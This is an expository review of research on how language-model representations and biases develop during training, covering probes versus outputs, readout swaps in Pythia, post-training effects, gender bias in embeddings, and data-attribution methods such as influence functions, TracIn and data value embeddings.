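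In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer language models on an artificial language and found that changes in the layers' vectors between checkpoints correlated with changes in performance. A correlation across checkpoints doesn't show that the new vectors caused the better performance. To test that, researchers have to separate the steps by which the model computes its output, or change some vectors while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

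### Three parts of a change in a logit

Between two checkpoints, the last hidden state h changes by Δh and a token's readout row w by Δw, so the token's logit changes from h · w to (h + Δh) · (w + Δw). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old logit gives

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term is the effect of changing the hidden state while keeping the old row, and the second is the effect of changing the row while keeping the old hidden state. The third is nonzero only if both change. He and colleagues point out that the outputs give only the sum of the three, so a better prediction could come from a change in the hidden state, the readout or both.

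The formula also works for the difference between two logits, if w is the difference between the two tokens' rows. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the second is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. The "are" row minus the "is" row is (−1, 0) at an early checkpoint and (−1, 1) at a later one. A positive logit difference means "are" has a higher logit than "is".

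| Hidden state | Score with early readout | Score with later readout |
|---|---|---|
| early, plural: (1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| early, singular: (1, −2) | −1 | −3 |
| later, plural: (1, 3) | −1 | 2 |
| later, singular: (1, −3) | −1 | −4 |

The early model outputs "is" every time and is right half the time, although its hidden states already separate plural from singular perfectly. For the plural sentence, the score rises from −1 to 2 between the checkpoints. The new hidden state alone adds 0, the new readout alone adds 2, and the third term adds 1.

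He and colleagues use two tests to separate these parts. In the first, they train a linear probe to tell from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural, without using the readout. In the example, the probe would learn to use the second number in the hidden state and get every sentence right. The second test, a readout swap, computes the logits from one checkpoint's hidden state using another checkpoint's readout, which corresponds to moving along a row of the table.

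Each test has limits. Researchers train the probe on the right answers, so it can find a direction that the model never uses. High accuracy therefore shows only that the information is present. A swap measures only the second term, and it pairs a hidden state with a readout that was trained with different hidden states.

### When the readout changes

He and colleagues tracked the readout through training by fitting a crosscoder to the tokens' readout rows at 32 checkpoints. Each feature represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and the length of its decoder vector determines how far the feature moves those tokens' logits for a given hidden state.

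They fitted crosscoders to Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The features accounted for 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows, although each row used only about 1% to 2% of them at any checkpoint.

The researchers then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the decoders' lengths and directions. They combined the six into a score that is high only when several kinds of change happen together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To see whether chance could produce such a peak, they shifted each of the six measures in time independently and recalculated the score. The Pythia peaks stood out from these shifted versions (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest).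 In OLMo 2, the score peaked at 1% to 3% of the main training stage, but this peak didn't stand out (p = 0.12).

The timing of the Pythia window is fairly robust, since 20 of the 21 crosscoders that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia models gave the same window. The measured changes in individual features over training depend heavily on which checkpoints are included. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early and then faded, but only 0.02% did when the checkpoints before step 256 were left out.

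A crosscoder can show when the rows change but not what they come to encode. To find that out, the researchers trained probes on the readout rows to recognise 35 word categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% at the end of the model's training, and all 35 categories had become recognisable by step 1,000. Part of the final accuracy came from variants such as "dog" and "Dog" being split between the probes' training and test sets. When the researchers kept such variants in the same set, the final median was 84% and one category never became recognisable, but the timing hardly changed.

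Papadimitriou and Prince found that the fit between Pythia's embeddings and grammar peaked much later, at around 15% of training. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues' score measures how fast the readout is changing, while Papadimitriou and Prince's correlation measures how well the vectors fit a hypothesis at a given time. If the fit at five successive checkpoints were 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.42, it would change fastest between the first and second checkpoints and peak at the fourth. He and colleagues also measure speed against the logarithm of the step number, so the stretch from step 500 to 1,600 counts as much as the one from 50,000 to 160,000.

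A WordNet probe needs only one direction that separates a category, such as animals, from everything else, while the correlation depends on the distances between all pairs of words. A category can therefore become recognisable early while those distances are still changing.

### Subject number at step 512

He and colleagues' main result concerns the same early period. They gave the Pythia models unfinished sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", using a simple set in which the noun before the verb is always singular and a varied set with more nouns and verbs. They compared a probe's accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scored the right verb form above the wrong one, and the same share with readouts from other checkpoints.

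| Model and sentences | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, varied | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, simple | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, varied | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% |

At step 512, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the hidden state, but the model's output was at chance. Judging by the output alone would therefore date the learning of subject number too late. The delay was short, since the output had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, but the released checkpoints can't show exactly how long it lasted.

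The hidden states, as well as the readout, probably had to change before the model could answer correctly. At step 512, no readout from an intermediate checkpoint scored above 49% on these sentences. In each of those readouts, the rows for the two verb forms did not differ along the direction the probe had found.

The step-0 column matters because a probe can do well even on an untrained network. In the task of picking the greater of two numbers, the probe was right 86% of the time on the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. The probe had probably learned a value for each number from the identity of its token. The finished model's output was right only 63% of the time, but this gap doesn't show that the model had compared the numbers without outputting the result.

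The output doesn't always lag behind the probe. In sentences that call for "himself" or "herself", both improved at about the same time. But after phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", the accuracy of a probe on Pythia-1B rose from 56% at the start of training to 100%, while the output reached only 79% by the end. A model that scores the right verb form above the wrong one may still not write it. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored the right form higher in 75% of these sentences, but that form was never the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary.

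### What the readout swaps show

Replacing an early model's readout with a later one could improve ordinary next-token prediction. He et al. tested this in Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Using the readout from step 1,000 lowered the average loss by 1.50 for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 for those from step 512.

These averages barely reflect English, which supplied only 2.3% of the test tokens but about 97% of the Pile, Pythia's training text. By this measure, the readout lagged only slightly on English. The best readout lowered the English loss by 0.05 at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the loss for step-256 hidden states by 0.73.

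The keys and cabinet example comes from a different swap, which applied Pythia-1B's final readout to its hidden states from step 1,000. On the simple sentences, the final readout was right 92.5% of the time, while the model's own readout at step 1,000 was right 80.0% of the time. The early hidden states seem to have already contained the answer and lacked only a fully trained readout.

A control experiment weakens this conclusion. He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between rows, so the final readout's advantage should have survived if it came from how the rows were arranged relative to each other. The advantage depended instead on the exact directions of the rows. The example still shows that a prediction depends on which readout the researcher uses, but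 it is weak evidence that the readout limited the early model. In the next-token test, however, rotation did not change which readouts worked best for hidden states from steps 256 and 512.

The same weakness affects an experiment on individual features, which again used hidden states from step 1,000. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the final readout was right 90.0% of the time on half of the simple sentences. Removing eight features lowered accuracy to 48.7%, while removing eight comparable random ones raised it to 93.1%. This is good causal evidence about how that combination of hidden states and readout produces its answers, but the model never used the combination during training.

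Swaps can also reveal a faulty checkpoint. When Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000 were paired with later readouts, the loss was 2.50 with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with step 116,000, and 2.95 with step 130,000. The hidden states were the same each time, so the problem lies in the step-116,000 readout. Pythia-160M trained on the same data in the same order without such a jump, so the training text is probably not the cause. Without this comparison, a researcher might have searched the batches before step 116,000 for an explanation.

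### The same data with different timing

To test whether the readout's learning speed affects when abilities appear, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters each. All four started from the same weights and trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in Pythia's order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peaked | Loss at step 128, compared with normal | Final loss |
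|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of normal | 128 | 0.88 higher | 3.405 |
| normal | 64 | – | 3.381 |
| four times normal | 32 | 1.20 lower | 3.369 |

A faster readout developed earlier and gave much better predictions early in training, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end. The fourth model had the normal learning rate but half the usual warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its maximum. Its features peaked at the same step as in the normal run. Its final loss was 3.350, and the final losses of all four models were within 0.06 of one another.

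The output also caught up with the probe sooner when the readout learned faster. The gap had closed by step 1,024 in every run except the slowest, where it took until step 2,048. But the probe predicted only how common the next token would be, in four classes from rare to frequent. The experiment therefore doesn't show directly that a faster readout would make a model's output reflect subject number earlier.

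These models trained on identical text at every step, but their outputs improved at different times. So when an ability appears in the output between two checkpoints, its timing alone is poor evidence that the text used between them caused it. Comparisons of training corpora have the same problem when training stops early, if the models also differ in how fast their readouts learn.

He and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so they can't say how much the timing would vary between random seeds. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so it may matter less in larger models. Because the gradients for the other layers pass through the readout, changing its learning rate also changed the hidden states. The experiment therefore measures how the readout's learning rate affects the whole model, not the second term of the formula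 alone.

### How post-training changes the answers

After this first stage of training, developers usually train a model further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers people prefer, so that it works as an assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether this post-training changes the information in a model's vectors or how the model uses that information to answer. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

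The first task was to say whether a German text was by a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock took the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human" as each text's score, and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance. A d′ of 1.35 means the AI text scores higher in 83% of pairs, and a negative d′ means the human text usually scores higher.

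Linear probes on the hidden states separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance or below it. Post-training made them slightly worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average and in 14 of 18 comparisons. The result for a given model and type of text often depended on the wording of the question, and d′ fell with all three wordings that Laubrock tried in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the information missing from the models' answers was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style.

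Post-training often helped in a second task, in which the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest possible d′ for this set of statements is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, before and after post-training | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54, 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54, 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54, 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
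| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54, 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus encoded the information, but it had either little effect on their outputs or the opposite of the expected effect. Laubrock trained another probe on statements without "not" and applied it to negated ones. For the base models, it labelled true statements false and false ones true. The direction it found seems to encode whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what the sentence says about them, which may explain the weak or reversed effects.

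A probe can score perfectly both before and after post-training even if the vectors have changed. Laubrock used activation patching, copying hidden states from one version of a model into the other at chosen positions in the prompt. From about the middle layers on, the hidden states after the statement accounted for the whole difference between the versions. In earlier layers, the results depended on the model. Copying only the fine-tuned version's hidden states for the statement itself into the base version of OLMo 2, at layer 12, improved the base version's answers by 82% of the difference between the two. In Apertus, the same change never produced more than 23%. So in OLMo 2, post-training also changed how the model represents a negated statement.

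Laubrock then changed the training data. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 questions about whether a news text was by a human or an AI. In one condition the answers to these questions were correct, and in another they were random. These are the average d′ values over three seeds:

| Test texts | Correct answers in training | Random answers in training |
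|---|---|---|
| other news texts from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| short chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The added questions greatly improved the answers about news and textbooks but made those about chats worse than chance. The features that mark AI writing in news partly mark human writing in chats. A probe that Laubrock had trained on the base model's vectors for news texts also reversed the human and AI labels on chats. The fine-tuned model's answers about individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the probe's.

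Meanwhile, the vectors for the texts had hardly changed. Probes trained on the base model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model at the text's tokens, but not at the position where the model forms its answer. An analysis that compared only the vectors for the texts would have missed the effect of the added data.

The experiment shows that a small amount of data can redirect a model's answers, but it doesn't show that this happened in the original post-training. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline in the official version of OLMo 2. Laubrock searched that version's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. This fits the pattern of the results, but it is only a correlation.

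### Gender from the corpus to a task

An older study, *The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), followed one property from the corpus to a task. It used an LSTM, a type of language model that processes text one word at a time and has no attention. The model trained for 40 passes over about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and used the same embeddings for its input and readout.

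The researchers first looked at how the input embeddings came to represent gender. At each checkpoint, they trained a classifier on 82 pairs of words such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy reached about 85% after the first pass through the corpus and settled at about 93% after three. This information became increasingly concentrated in a single coordinate, which after four passes could distinguish the words almost as well on its own. That coordinate mainly marked female words, while the information about male words was spread over the others.

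They then measured how far the vectors of 54 occupations, such as "nurse" and "engineer", leaned towards the female or male side, and compared the result with counts from the corpus. Early in training, an occupation's frequency best predicted its bias, but frequency mattered less later. By about the middle of the first pass, the difference between an occupation's PMI with male words and with female words predicted its bias better than either PMI alone. The female bias of "nurse", which occurs 783 times in the corpus, appeared earlier than that of "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. But "nurse" is also more strongly associated with female words, so frequency may not be the reason.

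Van der Wal and colleagues tested the model on sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar". They measured whether its last hidden state was more similar to the one it produced when "man" replaced the occupation or when "woman" did. At the end of training, an occupation's gender bias in the input embeddings correlated with its bias in this task at about 0.6.

To test whether the embeddings caused the bias in the task, they removed gender from the embeddings of the trained model. If g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, this means replacing each word vector w with

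w − (w · g) g

In the four-word example with the theatre and the monastery, removing the gender direction turns both "actor", (1, 0.5), and "actress", (1, −0.5), into (1, 0). One direction rarely contains all the gender information, so the researchers looked for the next-best gender direction, removed it too, and repeated the procedure up to ten times.

The bias in the task fell, and for the first three rounds the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly got worse. The procedure worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass, presumably because gender had become concentrated in fewer directions. At the end of training, the average bias fell to just above 0.01, where 0 would mean occupations are as similar to "man" as to "woman".

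In the embeddings, the first round reduced the bias of typically female occupations and increased that of typically male ones, but in the task it mainly reduced the male bias. Van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. Someone who checks only the embeddings after such a correction may therefore misjudge its effect on the model's behaviour.

The researchers changed the embeddings and left the other weights alone, so they showed that the embeddings affected the task. They didn't change the corpus, so they found only a correlation between the counts and the embeddings. The task also compares hidden states, so it doesn't show what the model would write.

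### Later findings in transformers

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints of transformer language models. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, this bias rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards.

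The researchers also compared the bias with PMI in samples of the models' own training data. The more strongly the corpus associated "Italy" with "lazy" rather than "diligent", the more the models tended to favour the stereotype, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. In both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-1B, this correlation was absent at the start of training and present from step 2,000. But the bias measure depends on the models' output probabilities, and in Pythia-1B, step 2,000 comes just after the readout reorganises, so the associations may have been present in the hidden states earlier.

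Yahia and colleagues tested which hidden states the bias depends on by adding noise to the input embedding of a word such as "Italy" and then restoring the original hidden state at one position and layer. If the preference for the stereotype was 0.4 originally, 0.1 with the noise and 0.25 after the restoration, then that hidden state recovered half of the preference lost to the noise. They also exchanged hidden states between base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training largely preserved which hidden states mattered and changed the models' preferences only slightly.

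The influence of the corpus was harder to determine. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 billion-parameter models trained on different data. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. When they mixed two corpora, the overall score on one test ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, with no steady trend as the share of one corpus increased.

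Some of these differences could be due to chance. In ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the overall scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. The corpus comparison used one training run per corpus, so a difference of a few points in a single type of bias could easily come from the seed.

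## Tracing a change to documents and training steps

A newspaper archive can hold more than a million articles, too many to remove each one in turn and retrain the model without it. Researchers instead train once, estimate what each document contributed, and retrain a few times to check the estimates.

### Bias in GloVe vectors

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each document in a corpus adds to a gender bias in GloVe vectors. GloVe, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector. It starts from a table X of how often each pair of words occurs close together, and training minimises

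Σ f(X_ij) × (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − ln X_ij)²

Here w_i is the vector for word i, u_j is a separate context vector for word j, and b_i and c_j are single numbers. The function f gives frequent pairs more weight, up to a limit.

The bias score comes from an earlier test that uses four lists of eight words: science words such as "astronomy", arts words such as "symphony", male words such as "he" and female words such as "hers". For any word, let g be its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The score is

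bias = (average g of science words − average g of arts words) / standard deviation of g over both lists

Suppose two science words have g = 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.073, so the score is 0.12 / 0.073 = 1.64. In vectors trained on the New York Times, the score averaged 1.14. A document's contribution is the score with the document in the training data minus the score without it.

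To get the score without it, Brunet and colleagues needed the vectors that GloVe would have learned from the rest of the corpus. They estimated them with an influence function, a formula from statistics for how the best weights move when a few of the n training examples change:

new weights ≈ old weights − (1/n) × H⁻¹ × (new gradients − old gradients)

The gradients are of the loss on the changed examples, taken at the old weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move away from their best values. The weights move less in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

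Suppose a model has one weight θ, a loss of ½(θ − z)² on example z, and the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3. There, the gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. If we delete this example, its new gradient is 0, so the estimated weight is 3 − ¼ × (0 + 3) = 2.25. Retraining would give 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate is off because H still includes the deleted example, which matters much less when there are a million examples.

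For GloVe, H is hard to invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. The New York Times model has about 86 million parameters, with a vocabulary of 213,687 words and vectors of 200 numbers. Brunet and colleagues therefore kept u, b and c at their trained values and let only the word vectors w change. The part of the loss that contains the vector for "astronomy" then contains no other word vector, so changing the vector for "symphony" doesn't affect the gradient for "astronomy". This makes every entry of H that links two different words zero and leaves one 200 by 200 block for each word, which a computer can easily invert.

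The algorithm trains GloVe once and then goes through the corpus document by document:

1. Subtract the document's word-pair counts from X.
2. For each of the 32 words in the bias test that occurs in the document, estimate its new vector from its own block of H.
3. Recompute the score with these vectors and subtract it from the original score.

The other 213,000 or so vectors don't enter the score, so there is no need to update them.

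### How well the predictions matched retraining

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million New York Times articles. They used the gender score and a second score that measures whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are.

They could not check single documents. Retraining on the same New York Times text with a different random seed changes the gender score by about 0.12 (one standard deviation), which is far more than a typical article does. Instead they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents that, according to the estimates, most increased or most decreased a bias. They retrained five times for each set and compared the average score with the prediction. These are the values of r², the share of the variation in the actual scores that the predictions explain:

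| Corpus | Gender score | Instruments and weapons score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English Wikipedia | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| New York Times | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Each value rests on only ten sets, all chosen because the predicted effect was large. The method ranks large effects very well, but the test therefore gives little information about ordinary documents. When removing a set reversed the bias, the predicted change was too small, although the ranking of the sets still held. Of the 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

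Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the New York Times corpus, reversed the gender bias. On Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that the method ranked highest lowered the bias by 40%. Removing the ten picked by a simpler method, which recomputed the bias directly from pointwise mutual information, lowered it by only 4%. The estimates came from GloVe, but removing the selected articles also changed the bias in word2vec. Without the 10,000 New York Times articles that most increased the bias, word2vec's score fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

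Most of the top articles were unsurprising. Several that increased the bias were obituaries of male astronomers, and one that decreased it was about the obstacles women face in astronomy. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms for them and some of the male or female words, so a search for articles that mention both "physics" and "he" would have missed them.

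Astronomy is prominent partly because of how the score is calculated. "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. The score weights all eight words in a list equally, so it is sensitive to those few documents. The reversal after removing 0.07% of the articles is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper's gender bias as a whole came from a thousand articles.

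### Adding up gradients over checkpoints

The order of the documents affects a language model but not GloVe, which fits a fixed table of counts. Language model training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The influence function has no term for the order, and its derivation assumes a minimum. Other methods follow the training path instead.

The simplest, TracIn, dates from 2020 and needs only checkpoints and learning rates. Suppose the model takes one step of plain gradient descent on a document. The weights move by −η times the document's gradient, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on a test text then falls by about η times the dot product of the document's gradient and the test text's gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the document also improves the prediction of the test text. TracIn adds this up over the checkpoints:

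influence = Σ η × (document's gradient · test text's gradient)

With this sign, a positive number means that the document helped. Here is a document that helps early in training and hurts later:

| Checkpoint | Document's gradient | Test text's gradient | Dot product | Times η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | +2 | +0.2 |
| late | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.1 |

The total is +0.1, so TracIn scores the document as mildly helpful. A researcher who had only the late checkpoint would call it harmful. Adding up the checkpoints makes the most sense when the model trains on the same documents many times. In a single pass, the model trains on this document once, and only the checkpoint closest to that step reflects an update that actually happened. If that was the early checkpoint, +0.2 is the better estimate of the document's direct effect.

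The formula also works for quantities other than a loss, such as the distance between two vectors. To estimate which text moved "neutrino" and "neutrinos" closer together in Pythia after step 20,000, a researcher could take the gradient of the distance between their embeddings at a checkpoint and compare it with the gradient of the loss on each sequence in the next batches. This would capture only each sequence's direct effect on the distance. A sequence can also change the layers above the embeddings, which affects the gradients of all later text. Pythia's training also used Adam, so its steps differ from the plain gradient steps in the formula.

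### Why use the word-embedding layer?

Calculating TracIn with every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often used only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued for using the first layer, the input embeddings, mainly because of what they call the cancellation effect. Nearly every training example changes the weights of the last layer, and many of these changes cancel out. If one example changes a weight by +5 and another by −4, the weight moves by only 1, but both examples get large TracIn scores. Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation by dividing the total size of the changes by the net distance the weights moved, which gives 9 in this example. In a small news classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the embedding layer and 2,966 for the last layer.

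The embedding layer also takes less compute than one might expect from its size. BERT-base, one of the models in the study, has 23 million numbers in its embedding table, but a text produces gradients only for the rows of the words it contains. The dot product of two texts' gradients is therefore a sum over the words they share. This shortcut would not work for a language model with tied embeddings, where every row gets a gradient at each prediction.

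The sum over shared words captures more than word overlap, because each word's gradient passes back through all the layers and depends on the context. The gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between the first sentence and one with "not only". The sum also shows how much each word contributes. For one toxic comment and one training comment labelled non-toxic, the total was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. For another toxic comment and the same training comment, most of the total came from "end".

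To test the method, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples with the most helpful scores for a given test text, retrained, and measured how the probability of the correct label changed. A larger fall means that the method had found examples that really mattered. These are averages over different numbers of removed examples:

| Task | Last layer | Embedding layer, ten strongest words per text |
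|---|---|---|
| toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.099 |
| news topics | −0.021 | −0.174 |
| whether one sentence follows from another | +0.006 | −0.198 |

These were all classification tasks with small models. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) repeated the comparison with larger models, including Mistral 7B, in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. The cancellation ratio was a poor guide to which layers work, since its correlations with final accuracy were between −0.4 and 0.3. With TracIn, the embedding layer did best in the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, but early and middle attention layers were usually better in the larger models. On Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random.

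The two studies contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind a single prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for bad labels that hurt a whole task. Both found the last layer weak when they used ordinary scores. But Vitel and Chhabra also tried replacing the average of the scores with a voting scheme, in which each validation example gives points to the training examples with the lowest influence on it. This moved TracIn on Mistral's last layer from twelfth place to joint first. So part of the last layer's problem is the averaging, because a few very large scores can outweigh all the others.

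### Data value embeddings

TracIn ignores what later training does to a document's effect. The data value embedding of Wang and colleagues includes it. For an example z that the model trains on at step s of a run with T steps, it is

η_s × (I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) × … × (I − η_(s+1) H_(s+1)) × gradient of z

where H_k is the Hessian of the batch at step k and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian of 2, each later step multiplies the example's effect by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After ten steps, 11% of the effect is left.

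In a real model, the shrinkage depends on the direction. A batch's Hessian is large in the directions that matter for predicting that batch, so later text on the same subject erases much of an example's separate effect, while unrelated text leaves most of it in place. Wang and colleagues calculate the embeddings starting at the last training step and working backwards. To make this feasible, they approximate each Hessian from the batch's gradients, compress the gradients with random projections, and treat the layers as independent.

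Wang and colleagues checked the resulting estimates of leave-one-out effects against actual retraining, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The estimates ranked the examples much as retraining did, whether an example was removed from the last pass through the data or from all passes. The ordinary influence function gives the same score in both cases, and its ranking was barely related to the actual effects. The test supports the mathematics but doesn't show how accurate the method is for a language model, where the compression is much stronger and the optimizer is usually Adam. The switch to Adam may matter a lot for the embedding table, because Adam enlarges the steps of rare tokens.

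Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and calculated how much each batch influenced the final model's loss, adjusting for the learning rate. They found three stages:

- In a very short period at the start, influence was exceptionally high. The gradients are large then and shrink quickly, so later training never fully erases the effect of these batches.
- In a long stretch that followed, influence was low. These batches had moderate gradients, and a great deal of similar text came after them.
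- In the rest of training, influence rose steadily, because the later a batch came, the less text followed it.

If timing matters this much, Merullo and colleagues' conclusion that it makes no difference when co-occurrences happen may hold only for shuffled text.

To test the stages, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with a procedure that picks training examples whose gradients resemble those of a validation set. Using the procedure only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, less than half of the run in total, worked nearly as well as using it throughout. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps, under 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement. These results from actual training are evidence about the stages, but they do not confirm the scores of individual documents, because the procedure did not use data value embeddings to pick examples.

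An exact copy of a passage doesn't always have the highest influence score for it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles, which included a passage about a military video game, and looked for the text that most influenced the model's prediction of that passage. The passage itself ranked first after the second and third passes. After the first pass, an article about the history of a war ranked higher, because the model had trained on the video game passage during the stretch of low influence.

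### Influence that changes sign

In the TracIn example, the document's influence went from positive to negative. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict when such reversals happen in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They start from the premise that networks often learn in stages, and that an example may help with one stage and hinder the next.

One version of the influence function does not require the model to be at a minimum. It starts from a checkpoint, samples many slightly different sets of weights, and records the losses on two examples, i and j, under each set. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, more training on i should also help with j. The score is the negative of their covariance, so a negative score means that i helps with j.

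Now suppose the model is moving from one kind of solution to another, and that a fraction p of the sampled weights already belongs to the new kind. The covariance then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each kind of solution. The other comes from the difference between them:

p × (1 − p) × (change in i's loss) × (change in j's loss)

If the new solution lowers one loss by 1 and the other by 2, this part is 0.02 at p = 0.01, 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, then falls again. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples the transition affects most. If one loss falls and the other rises, the peak has the opposite sign. The covariance within each kind of solution can also differ, so the sign may stay reversed after the transition.

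The researchers first tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of a few animals and plants. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats, the order Nava and Wyart's theory predicts for word embeddings. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but made it worse at "sparrow" once it began to separate mammals from birds. This harm peaked just as mammals and birds split apart in the hidden layer.

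Retraining without "dog" gave a similar curve. In another experiment, leaving an example out for only a short part of training had the largest effect when the example's estimated influence was at its peak. These results are strong evidence that timing matters in such a small network. The effect of the same text can reverse just because the network has learned more.

Lee and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia language models and sorted tokens from a sample of the Pile into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that continue a repeated pattern, and averaged the influence of each class on every other. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to hurt each other as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated patterns on one another grew from around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined.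 Earlier research found that Pythia's mechanism for continuing repeated sequences develops over about the same period.

This part of the evidence is weaker because the agreement in timing is a correlation and the researchers did not retrain Pythia. They did experiment on a small language model by giving repeated patterns extra weight at different times. The mechanism formed fastest when the extra weight came just as it was starting to develop, and extra weight before then helped much less.

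The Pythia scores also estimate the effect that more text of some kind would have at a given checkpoint, not the effect that the text in the batches around that checkpoint had. To trace a change to its source, a researcher would have to combine the scores with the order of the training data.

### Cost, assumptions and benchmark results

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | Main weakness |
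|---|---|---|---|
| influence function for GloVe | finished vectors and each document's word-pair counts | the context vectors stay the same | underestimates changes that reverse the bias |
| TracIn | checkpoints and learning rates | each checkpoint represents the steps around it | opposite effects at different times cancel out |
| data value embedding | gradients recorded at every training step | plain gradient descent is close enough to Adam | nobody can add it to a finished run without rerunning it |
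| stagewise influence | checkpoints and repeated sampling around each one | the sampled weights resemble the paths that training could take | does not identify the text the model actually used |

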